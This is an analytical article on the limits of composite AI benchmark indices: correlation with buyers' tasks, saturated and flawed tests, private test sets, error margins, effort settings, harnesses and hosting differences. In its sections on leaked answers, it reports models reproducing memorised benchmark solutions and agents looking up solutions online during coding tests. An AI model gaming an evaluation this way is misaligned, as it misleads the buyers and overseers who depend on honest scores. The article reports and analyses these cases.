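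*Language Equality has a Price* (2026) comes closer to a buyer's situation. It tested models in conversations across European languages and compared the order of five of them with their order on four outside benchmarks. The paper reports agreement as Kendall's tau, which converts to the share of model pairs that two tests rank in the same order. Five models make ten pairs, and the conversation tests ranked eight of them in the same order as LMArena (now called Arena), seven as GPQA Diamond, six as Humanity's Last Exam, and five, no better than chance, as the web-research test BrowseComp.

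These samples are too small for a firm estimate, but they suggest that, of two leading models, the one with the higher score also does better on another test perhaps six times in ten. That is well below the three in four that Epoch's median implies.

### Checks against private and workplace tasks

To test an index directly, researchers would score the same models on a company's private tasks and publish the correlation with the index. The closest they have come is three indirect comparisons.

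*EHR-Bench* (2026) tests models on recruitment work in Chinese, using one public and one private collection of tasks. Five models ranked in very similar orders on the two collections, even when the researchers removed any one of six groups of abilities from both. This is some evidence that public tasks can stand in for private ones. But both collections cover the same job, so the result doesn't show that a general index would have predicted the ranking on either.

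*Exploring Differences Between Tabular Enterprise Data and Public Benchmarks* (2026) compared programs that make predictions from tables of data and found that their ranking on public benchmarks did not carry over to business data. These programs are not language models, so the study is only a warning that company data can be very different from public tests.

*MÖVE* (2026) tested 39 mostly older models on summarizing documents, answering questions and extracting topics for the German public sector, partly with documents its creators had collected. GPT-4o Mini, a small and cheap model, came first overall in a statistical tie with nine others. On question answering, 16 models tied for the lead. GPT-4o Mini was also the judge for several measures, which may have helped it. Still, the ties suggest that many models do about equally well on routine document work, where a higher index score may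 make very little difference.

### How large a lead has to be

The three-in-four figure is an average over all pairs, including close ones and very unequal ones. A buyer who knows the actual gap can do better. On the same bell-curve assumptions, if one model leads another by *d* standard deviations on an index, its chance of also winning on another test is

Φ(r × d / √(2 × (1 − r²)))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. Suppose that index scores have a standard deviation of 12 points and that the correlation with the buyer's tasks is 0.7. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index when it launched:

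| Opponent | Opponent's score | Claude Opus 5.5's lead | Chance that it wins on the other test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57 | 1 point | 52% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 | 12 points | 76% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 26 | 32 points | 97% |

The one-point lead has almost no predictive value. The 12-point lead is a useful predictor but can be wrong, as it was on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Claude Opus 5.5. Only the 32-point lead is large enough to justify choosing a model without further testing, at least for work that resembles the benchmarks.

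Zeng and Papailiopoulos saw the same pattern in real scores. When they used their estimates to fill in missing results, they ordered two models correctly on a benchmark 83.8% of the time. This rose to 92.1% for models whose true scores differed by at least five points, so most of their mistakes were on pairs closer than that.

The formula also gives a cutoff for a shortlist. If the correlation is 0.7, a buyer who accepts a one-in-ten chance of wrongly rejecting a model can drop those more than about 22 points behind the leader. If it is 0.8, the cutoff is about 16 points. Either way, the shortlist will be longer than the top three, and it may include much cheaper models.

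A composite is most reliable for tracking progress, because a long-term trend measures the same wide range of abilities that exaggerates how well tests agree on current models. No plausible change in the mix of tests would make a leading model from 2023 look as capable as one from 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the best models gain 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

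## Why the tests inside an index keep changing

A composite can track progress only while its tests still distinguish between models, and AI tests quickly stop doing so. Artificial Analysis released nine numbered versions of its Intelligence Index between January and November 2026. The first, version 4.0, had ten tests. By version 5.0.1, six of those were gone and the other four remained only in new editions.

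Some tests stop distinguishing between the best models because those models get nearly everything right. Others turn out to have errors in their answer keys, or their answers leak into the models' training data.

### Scores near the ceiling

In version 4.0, Artificial Analysis dropped MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) because the best models were already scoring close to the maximum. According to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 90.1% on MMLU-Pro. On AIME 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 96.88% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 96.68%. That test has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 percentage points, so the 0.2-point gap between the two models was a small fraction of one problem.

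A score near the top of Epoch's S-shaped curve is a poor measure of ability. With a slope of 0.1, one extra percentage point at a score of 97% adds about 3.4 index points, or roughly three months of progress at the pace Epoch estimates, so a model that gets lucky on one question can look a whole release ahead.

Tests also fail to separate models when scores are near zero. When CritPt joined the index in January, GPT-5.2 had the best score at 11.5%, as VentureBeat reported, and several models solved nothing. Those models were surely not equally good at physics, but CritPt could not rank them. Terminal-Bench-Science now has this problem with open-weight models, most of which score under 10%. A test hard enough to separate the leaders often gives little information about cheaper models, which may be the ones a buyer is considering.

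A saturated test can still be useful to a buyer. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions about its output, because it no longer distinguished the leading models. A company that needs text in a strict format can therefore choose among several models, and the cheapest may be good enough. Artificial Analysis still runs IFBench on new models and publishes the results.

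### Wrong answer keys

FrontierMath is the clearest case of a respected test with bad answers. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then found more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists the repairs released on June 12. Of the 300 problems in the first three tiers, Epoch corrected 123 and removed 5, a 43% error rate for which it had to adjust its index. Of the 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest, it corrected 12 and removed 7.

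Wrong answer keys narrow the gaps between models' scores. If no model matches the wrong keys in Tiers 1–3, two models that solve 80% and 70% of the sound problems score about 46% and 40%, so a gap of ten points shrinks to six. Wrong keys also make the test look much harder than it is. After the repairs, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, and Bogaart and colleagues reported higher scores across the board. The order of the models barely changed, because a wrong key affects every model about equally.

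The repaired Tier 4 soon stopped being a useful test of the leading models. Less than three months after the repair, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on it.

Smaller faults also matter when a test has few questions. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grader had been marking correct answers to one Tier 4 problem as wrong. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists the entries that had solved it: GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at three effort settings. The set has about 50 problems, so each is worth about two percentage points.

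Changes in grading also change Intelligence Index scores. Artificial Analysis found that SciCode, a test of scientific programming, marked correct programs wrong if they ran for more than 60 seconds, so it raised the limit to 300 seconds in version 4.2. A month earlier, in version 4.1.1, it had replaced the model judges on three tests and updated a fourth. Most models' scores moved by less than a point, but Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, though Meta had not changed the model.

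### Leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified was long the standard test of AI programming. Each of its 500 tasks is a real bug report from an open-source Python project. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests, and passes only if all the tests pass. OpenAI created this version in 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found bad grading and leaked answers.

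OpenAI had at least six software engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, one task required a function named `get_annotation`, but that name did not appear in the bug report. Other tests checked for fixes that were not part of the task description.

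That comes to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, which is close to that limit, although there seemed to be almost 20 points left to gain.

Some models had also seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included the detail that a later version of the software had added an `edit_only` parameter, which the hidden tests required and the task did not mention. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three other models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce parts of the original fixes or task descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash Preview did so for one task given only the task's ID number.

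OpenAI had a commercial reason to retire SWE-bench Verified, since the 80.9% score was from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. But OpenAI's evidence also covers its own models, and the tasks are public, so anyone can check them. Epoch AI's index still included the test in September 2026.

Agents can also look up an answer during the test. FrontierCode's tasks come from real open-source projects, so the finished change may be online. Artificial Analysis therefore scans the record of each attempt and scores the attempt zero if the agent looked up the solution.

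A developer can raise its scores without any leak. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could test many unreleased variants on the voting site Arena and publish only the best result, and that Meta had tested 27 before it released Llama 4. If all 27 variants were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would be expected to be about two standard errors above the variants' true level. Arena disputed parts of the analysis, but the arithmetic applies wherever a developer can test repeatedly and choose which results to publish.

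Once a benchmark matters commercially, developers know how to raise their scores on it. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard."

### From version 4.0 to version 5

Artificial Analysis has used all of these reasons for its changes, along with a wish to make the tests look more like paid work.

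| Version | Removed | Added or upgraded | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (January 2026) | MMLU-Pro, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | Saturation, and more economically useful tasks |
| 4.1 (June 16) | IFBench | New editions of GDPval-AA, Terminal-Bench and the customer support test | Saturation, and harder, more realistic work for agents |
| 4.2 (September 4) | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | Saturation, and private tests to prevent gaming |
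| 4.3 (September) | The customer support test, τ³-Banking | AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Harder tasks, broader workflows and another private test |
| 5.0 (October 27) | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, and new editions of AA-Omniscience, CritPt and Humanity's Last Exam | More private tests, and cleaner and harder questions |

GDPval-AA was the heaviest test in the index in June, at 20%. A likely reason for its removal is that its tasks are public and AA-Briefcase covers similar office work with private ones. SciCode and AA-LCR, a test of long documents, were public too. Saturation does not explain the removal of GDPval-AA, because its Elo ratings have no maximum.

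The swap has a drawback for buyers, because GDPval-AA covers 44 occupations, while AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks set in only four business scenarios. Artificial Analysis still publishes GDPval-AA separately, and someone choosing a model for a property manager's office, for example, may learn more from it than from AA-Briefcase.

### What a revision does to the score

The top score fell from 73 to about 50 when version 4.0 replaced version 3. The September revisions had a similar effect, but the size of the drop varied a lot from model to model:

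| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 | 38 | −14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 53 | 36 | −17 |

Because the drops range from 8 to 17 points, a buyer can't convert an old score to the new version by subtracting a fixed number. Rankings can also change. In August, Willison (2026) reported DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 one point ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna, but on version 4.3 Luna was two points ahead.

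Scores can also rise. GPT-6 Astra went from 61 to 53 in September and then to 57 on version 5, all at maximum effort. A reader would think the model had become worse or better depending on which two scores they compared.

When Artificial Analysis releases a new version of its index, it updates the scores on its site, but news articles, sales slides and old purchasing memos keep the earlier ones. A model with a score of 55 in a July memo is very different from one with a score of 55 on the site in November. Epoch avoids most of this problem by estimating ability on one continuous scale.

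### The problems that seven models always solved

CritPt shows how hard it is to compare even two editions of one test. Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the best model on the original problems in November 2026, with 35.7%. GPT-6 Astra scored 72% in October on the "hard subset" of the second edition. The physicists who wrote the test had revised the problems, and Artificial Analysis now gives the models a tool for running code.

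The hard subset is the 40 problems left after Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. This selection widens the gaps between those seven, but it can also hide weaknesses in other models. Suppose model E is one of the seven and model F is not, and both score 65% by solving 26 of the 40 hard problems. E solved all 30 of the removed problems, by definition, but F solves only 24. On the full set, E scores 80% and F scores 71%. The subset score leaves out F's failures on problems that the leading models solve reliably, which a physics department would want to know about before trusting F with routine calculations.

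Chance also affects which problems stay. If each of the seven models solves a problem 98% of the time, the probability that all 35 attempts succeed is 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. About half of such easy problems would therefore stay in the hard subset because at least one attempt failed. If the publisher scored the seven models on the same attempts it used to select the problems, those failures would lower their scores but not the score of a model released later.

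This second effect is tiny. On the easy problems that stayed, the seven models would appear to fail about 4% of the time instead of 2%. If ten of the 40 problems were like these, each of the seven would lose an average of half a percentage point, or 0.05 index points. The hidden weaknesses matter more, and a buyer can look for them because Artificial Analysis also reports results on all 70 problems.

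### Private tests

Artificial Analysis has dealt with leaks mainly by keeping more of its tests private. It put the private share of version 4.1 at half that of version 4.2, or 20%, although the published weights add up to 18%:

| Version | Components with private questions or answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | AA-Omniscience (12%), CritPt (6%) | 18% |
| 4.2 | AA-Omniscience (15%), AA-Briefcase (15%), CritPt (10%) | 40% |
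| 4.3 | The same, plus AutomationBench-AA (5%) | 45% |
| 5.0 | The same, plus FrontierCode 2.0 (15%) | 60% |

Private tests protect against the kind of memorization that OpenAI found, but a developer can still practice on similar tasks. Artificial Analysis publishes sample tasks for AA-Briefcase and sample questions for AA-Omniscience, and a developer can write thousands more in the same style. This may be good for buyers if the practice makes the model better at office work in general, not just at the test.

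Test questions can't be kept entirely secret from the developer of a proprietary model, because the tester has to send them to the developer's servers. Opening accounts under other names makes the questions harder to spot, but the developer still receives them. The developer of an open-weight model need never receive them, because testers can run the model on their own machines. Even without seeing the questions, a developer that pays for private testing before a launch can try several variants and release the one with the best score.

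Some private tests are available to certain developers. For example, Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, so OpenAI can study problems that its competitors cannot.

Outsiders can't check the questions in a private test. FrontierMath had only twelve public problems, and a private set from February 2025 was in use for more than a year before Epoch found how many of its answers were wrong. No independent mathematician could have found most of those errors. Public tests are not always fixed sooner, and OpenAI took 18 months to abandon SWE-bench Verified. But readers can check OpenAI's criticisms of that test themselves, whereas they have to take Epoch's word for both the errors and the repairs in FrontierMath.

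Artificial Analysis wrote two of the tests in version 5 of its index, AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, which together carry 30% of the weight. Another 30% depends on private material from outside groups: the physicists behind CritPt, the software company Zapier, and Cognition, which sells its own coding agent. An error in any of these tests would probably go unnoticed until the test's owner looked for it.

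The public samples help a little. Artificial Analysis adjusted its new public set of AA-Omniscience questions so that accuracy and hallucination rates match those on the private set. Outsiders can read the public questions to judge their quality and test models on them. If a model does much better on the public set than on the private one, its developer may have trained on the public questions. Publishers could provide a stronger safeguard by letting an independent auditor check a random sample of the private answers and publish the error rate.

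### Why the open-weight gap grew

The gap between the leader and the best open-weight entry grew from 3 points to 12 with version 5, but it had been large before. In January it was 9 points, with GPT-5.2 at 51 and GLM-4.7 at 42. In June the best open-weight models were 12 points behind the best model available to customers. Then, in July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI closed most of the gap by launching Kimi K3, which scored 57, with no change to the tests. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) shows the top three models, including Kimi K3, within three points of each other.

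The index's tests changed in October, which changed the scores of models that had stayed the same. GLM-5.3 scored at least 42 on version 4.3 and 32 on version 5, while GPT-6 Astra went from 53 to 57. The gap between them grew from at most 11 points to 25.

Artificial Analysis changed the index far more by replacing tests than by reweighting the ones it kept. It removed three tests that together made up 25% of the old index. Among the tests it kept, only GDP.pdf changed weight, falling from 10% to 5%. No model scored above 33% on GDP.pdf at launch, so halving its weight could change the gap between two models by at most about 1.65 points.

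The freed 30% of the weight went to Terminal-Bench-Science and FrontierCode. Claude Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3.1 Pro by 25 percentage points on Terminal-Bench-Science and by at least 18 on FrontierCode, where no open-weight model scored above 28%. Together the two tests account for at least 6.4 of the 12 index points.

Another explanation is that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to public tests, as Epoch suspects, and that this showed up on private tests. The results only partly fit this explanation. Kimi K3.1 Pro led every model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is public, but its two largest published deficits were also on public tests, HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science. Terminal-Bench-Science was probably too new for anyone to have tuned to it. But HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up selection from Humanity's Last Exam, which had been public since early 2025, so heavy tuning to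 public tests should have helped there.

The revision of AA-Omniscience is one hint in favor of the tuning explanation. Artificial Analysis removed 600 questions that it had already published. Scores fell by 2 points on average, but the median drop was only 0.6, so a few models must have lost much more than the rest. Those models may have learned the published questions. But Artificial Analysis also removed questions that were too easy and added new ones, so the drop could have other causes.

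Good evidence supports the third explanation, that harder tests separate models better. The gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings was 20 points on version 4.3 and 29 on version 5. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the gap grew from 10 points to 20. Tuning to public tests is unlikely to explain the wider gaps, because each comparison is between two settings of the same model.

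Still, that spread is 1.5 to 2 times as wide, which would turn a 3-point gap into a gap of 4.5 to 6 points. The rest of the 12 points probably reflects a real weakness of Kimi K3.1 Pro on research workflows, difficult coding and academic questions, which version 5 tests more severely. Images also widen the gap for some open-weight models, because Humanity's Last Exam in the old index had only text questions, while more than a quarter of HLE-Diamond's questions include an image.

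A buyer choosing a model for office work should not read too much into the 12-point gap. At least 11 of those points come from HLE-Diamond, Terminal-Bench-Science, CritPt and FrontierCode. The other five components make up half of the index, including all of its office-work tests, but add less than two points to the gap, partly because Kimi K3.1 Pro did so well on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

The 12-point gap was too optimistic, however, for a company that must run the model on its own machines. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were still unreleased, and the best downloadable models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 and GLM-5.3, scored 32. That was 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and 4 points behind Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5.

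## Error margins, effort settings and test setups

Adding tests to an index changes every model's score, but one model can also get very different scores on the same version. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index at maximum effort and 35 at low effort. The tasks chosen, the harness, the company that hosts the model and the judge that grades it also affect the score, usually by less. Buyers need to know roughly how large each effect is to decide whether a gap of one, three or ten points is meaningful.

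### The luck of the tasks

CritPt's hard subset has 40 physics problems. If the physicists had written 40 other problems of the same kind, each model would have scored somewhat higher or lower. The standard error is the typical size of that luck. For a model that passes a share *p* of *n* tasks, it is at most

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

Each task is scored 0 or 1, so scores with an average of *p* have a variance of p × (1 − p). Averaging over *n* independent tasks divides the variance by *n*, and the square root of the result is the standard error, in the same units as the score. If a model solves half of the 40 problems, its score has a standard error of √(0.25 / 40), or 7.9 percentage points. The same pass rate on the 1,000 questions of HLE-Diamond has a standard error of 1.6 points.

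Multiplying each error by the component's weight converts it to index points. With the task counts and weights that Artificial Analysis publishes for version 5.0.1, a model that scores 50% on everything has these errors:

| Component | Tasks | Standard error (percentage points) | Weight | Error in index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 70 | 6.0 | 15% | 0.90 |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 | 7.9 | 10% | 0.79 |
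| FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 | 4.4 | 15% | 0.65 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6.2 | 10% | 0.62 |
| GDP.pdf | 100 | 5.0 | 5% | 0.25 |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 1.6 | 10% | 0.16 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 657 | 2.0 | 5% | 0.10 |
| AA-Omniscience, accuracy | 3,000 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.09 |
| AA-Omniscience, non-hallucination | 1,500 | 1.3 | 5% | 0.06 |

Good luck on one test can offset bad luck on another, so the errors don't just add up. The total error is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 1.5 index points. Nearly all of it comes from the first four rows. CritPt has the same weight as HLE-Diamond but adds five times as much error.

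The figure of 1.5 is an upper limit because the error is largest at a pass rate of 50%. A model that scored 10% on everything would have a total error of about 0.9. Partial credit, which FrontierCode and AutomationBench-AA give, also makes results vary less.

The table leaves out AA-Briefcase because its Elo rating is not a pass rate. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis's leaderboard for GDPval-AA, its other office test, showed margins of about 25 Elo points either way. The same margin on AA-Briefcase would change the index by only 0.2 points. The true margin is probably larger, because AA-Briefcase has 91 tasks to GDPval-AA's 220, and those 91 come from just four business scenarios. A model that happens to suit one scenario therefore gains on many tasks at once.

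Statisticians usually give a margin of about two standard errors, which here is 3 points either way. A model with a published score of 50 might have scored from 47 to 53 on a different draw of similar tasks. Artificial Analysis's announcement of version 5 gives index scores as whole numbers with no margin.

### Why more runs do not replace more tasks

A model can also pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* with 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, using three models and two harnesses. Single-run pass@1 varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words.

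Repeating each task reduces this kind of luck but not the luck of which tasks are on the test. If each task is run *k* times, the variance of the score is

(variance between tasks + variance within tasks / k) / n

The first term is about some tasks being easier for the model than others, and no number of repeats reduces it. For example, take a model that always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third and has an even chance on the rest:

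| Test design | Attempts | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 66 tasks, 1 run each | 66 | 6.2 |
| 66 tasks, 3 runs each | 198 | 5.4 |
| 66 tasks, 100 runs each | 6,600 | 5.0 |
| 132 tasks, 1 run each | 132 | 4.4 |
| 198 tasks, 1 run each | 198 | 3.6 |

Running 132 tasks once gives a more precise estimate than running 66 tasks a hundred times. Treating the 198 attempts on Terminal-Bench 4.0 as 198 separate tasks would give an error of 3.6 points for this model, when the true figure is 5.4.

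Repeats do help answer the narrower question of how much the index would change if the company reran exactly the same tasks. If results on every component varied as much between attempts as those on SWE-bench Verified, that variation alone would give the total a standard error of about 0.6 index points, again leaving out AA-Briefcase. The difference between two models would have a standard error of about 0.8, so a one-point lead could easily disappear in a rerun.

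### How large a lead to take seriously

Two models that take the same tasks share much of the luck. If CritPt happens to have several unusually hard problems, both models lose points, and the difference between them hardly changes. The standard error of the difference is

error of one score × √(2 × (1 − c))

where *c* is the correlation between the two models' results from task to task. With an error of 1.5 points for each model:

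| Correlation between the models' results | Standard error of the difference | Lead of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 points | 4.3 points |
| 0.5 | 1.5 points | 3.1 points |
| 0.75 | 1.1 points | 2.2 points |

The correlation between two models' results matters as much as the gap between their scores. Suppose model G solves 36 of 66 tasks and model H solves 30. If G solved everything H solved and six more tasks, the models disagree on only those six, and two equally good models would produce a split that uneven only about 3% of the time. But if G solved 18 tasks that H failed and H solved 12 that G failed, equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 36% of the time. The scores are 55% and 45% in both cases, so a buyer needs task-by-task results to tell them apart.

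Three points is a sensible threshold for telling models apart on the Intelligence Index when only the totals are available. In October's results, Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and GPT-6 Astra at 57 were indistinguishable, GPT-6.1 Sol at 55 was borderline, and Gemini 4 Argon at 50 was clearly behind. In November, Artificial Analysis put Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59, which is also effectively a tie.

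The threshold covers luck only. It assumes that the publisher tested both models at the settings the buyer will use.

### Effort settings and cost

Nearly all the scores in the announcement of version 5 are for maximum effort, but many buyers will choose a lower setting because it is faster and cheaper. Claude Opus 5.5's scores at its lowest and highest settings differ by 23 points, almost twice its 12-point lead over Kimi K3.1 Pro. At low effort, Opus scored one point less than Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, did at maximum.

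In June 2026 Artificial Analysis began to publish costs per task alongside the scores. The figure is an average over the index's tasks that uses the same weights as the score. In the October results from Artificial Analysis, Opus cost $0.98 per task at low effort and $10.04 at maximum:

| Model and effort | Index v5 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 58 | $10.04 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 57 | $6.24 |
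| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum | 55 | $1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 35 | $0.98 |

At their best settings, Opus beat GPT-6.1 Sol by three or four points. At about a dollar a task, GPT-6.1 Sol at maximum effort beat Opus at low effort by 20 points. A company with 1,000 such tasks a month would pay $10,040 for Opus at maximum effort and $1,270 for Sol. A law firm could justify the extra $8,770 if Opus saved its lawyers a few dozen hours of corrections, but Opus's lead at the best settings is barely larger than the margin of error.

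Prices change quickly. In November, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score of 57 at about 15% of Astra's cost per task. A buyer who compared the two developers' best models in October and signed a long contract would already have been overpaying.

Providers bill by the token, a small unit of text, but a token's list price is a poor guide to the cost of a task. GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash* lists that open-weight model at $0.15 and $0.50, which are 13 and 20 times lower. Yet GLM-5.3-Flash cost $0.58 per index task, slightly less than half as much as Sol. Much of this mismatch comes from the number of tokens each model uses and the discount for input the provider has already processed. GLM-5.3-Flash was also slow, taking 42.7 minutes per task compared with a median of 13.8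 for similar models.

GPT-6 Astra shows the same effect in the other direction. Its tokens cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it used fewer of them, and Artificial Analysis found that it cost only 75% more per task. The two models got the same score on version 4.1.1 of the index.

The published cost is an estimate. Artificial Analysis combines the tokens used in its tests with live measurements of how much input each provider serves at a discounted rate. A company whose software sends new documents with every request would get less of that discount. For GDP.pdf, the published cost also excludes extracting text from the documents, which a buyer would have to pay for.

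### The harness can change the order of the models

In ARC-AGI-3, a model must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar puzzle games by playing them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the test, runs it with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and only the notes a model selects carry over from one move to the next. The provider adapter uses the developer's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long sessions.

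In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% without naming a harness, but its figures for GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon match Faisal's adapter scores. So GPT-6.2 probably leads Claude by about 2 points with the adapter but trails it by about 11 with the standard harness.

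The same list can mislead anyone who reads it as a history of progress. It shows GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 Astra at 99.95% in September, but the first score used the standard harness and the second used the adapter. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness. That is still a gain of about 55 points in two months, but more than a third of the apparent jump came from changing the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores on launch day, although OpenAI promoted only the higher one.

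In July, OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* described how GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose when the model could keep its reasoning and condense old context. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings keeps the comparison fair. ARC Prize now publishes both standard results and adapter results, which use provider-specific settings. A company that builds directly on one developer's tools can expect performance closer to the adapter result. One that sends requests to several developers through a single generic layer may lose those features and get performance closer to the standard result.

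ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the cost of the whole run at every effort setting. With costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars, they are:

| Effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
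| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Maximum effort was the cheapest setting on both harnesses, the reverse of the pattern for Claude Opus 5.5 on the Intelligence Index. This is probably because a model that reasons less makes more moves, and each move costs money. A buyer can't assume that a low setting saves money on long, interactive tasks. Effort changed the score by up to 45 points on the standard harness but hardly affected it with the adapter.

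The Intelligence Index involves similar choices. For its two Terminal-Bench components, Artificial Analysis uses a harness that never condenses the record of a session, so the model sees everything it has done so far. On GDP.pdf, the company extracts the text itself and sends it with images of the pages, instead of using the model developers' own document features. Surge AI, which created the test, sends the original PDF and uses a different judge, and Artificial Analysis warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. An accountant who uploads PDFs to a chatbot has a setup closer to Surge AI's.

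### The computers that run the test

Even the memory available to a test can change the result. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment from early 2026 in which Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 six times, with the same harness and tasks but different limits on computing resources. The strictest setup stopped a task as soon as it exceeded the recommended resources, and the loosest had no limits.

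The model scored 6 percentage points higher with no resource limits than with strict ones. Up to about three times the recommended resources, raising the limits mainly prevented crashes. Crashes and similar failures fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the score changed no more than chance could explain, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose faster than these failures fell, so the model must have been solving tasks it could not solve before.

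One task requires a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a large set of data-science packages, which under strict limits uses up the memory before they write any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed. The resource limit therefore affects the models' rankings as well as their scores.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory added 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, but it did not measure this. It recommends being skeptical of leads under 3 percentage points on such tests unless the setups are documented and matched.

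FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science together make up 40% of the Intelligence Index, so a 6-point shift on all three would move the total by 2.4 points. Since one company tests every model, most of that shift would affect all the models and leave their order unchanged. Comparing Terminal-Bench scores from two different websites is riskier. A provider's speed can also matter, because FrontierCode grades whatever the agent has finished when time runs out.

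### The same open-weight model from different hosts

Many companies sell access to the same open-weight models, but their versions don't all work equally well. A host can save money by storing the model's parameters less precisely or limiting the length of its answers, and the software that handles tool requests can have bugs. In August 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) drew attention to surprisingly large differences between hosts of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on a mathematics competition.

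A year later, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched the Endpoint Accuracy Index to measure such differences. The company tests a model's official weights on its own machines, runs the same tests through each host, and reports the host's result as a percentage of the reference result. The tests cover tool use, hard academic questions and long documents, which count equally.

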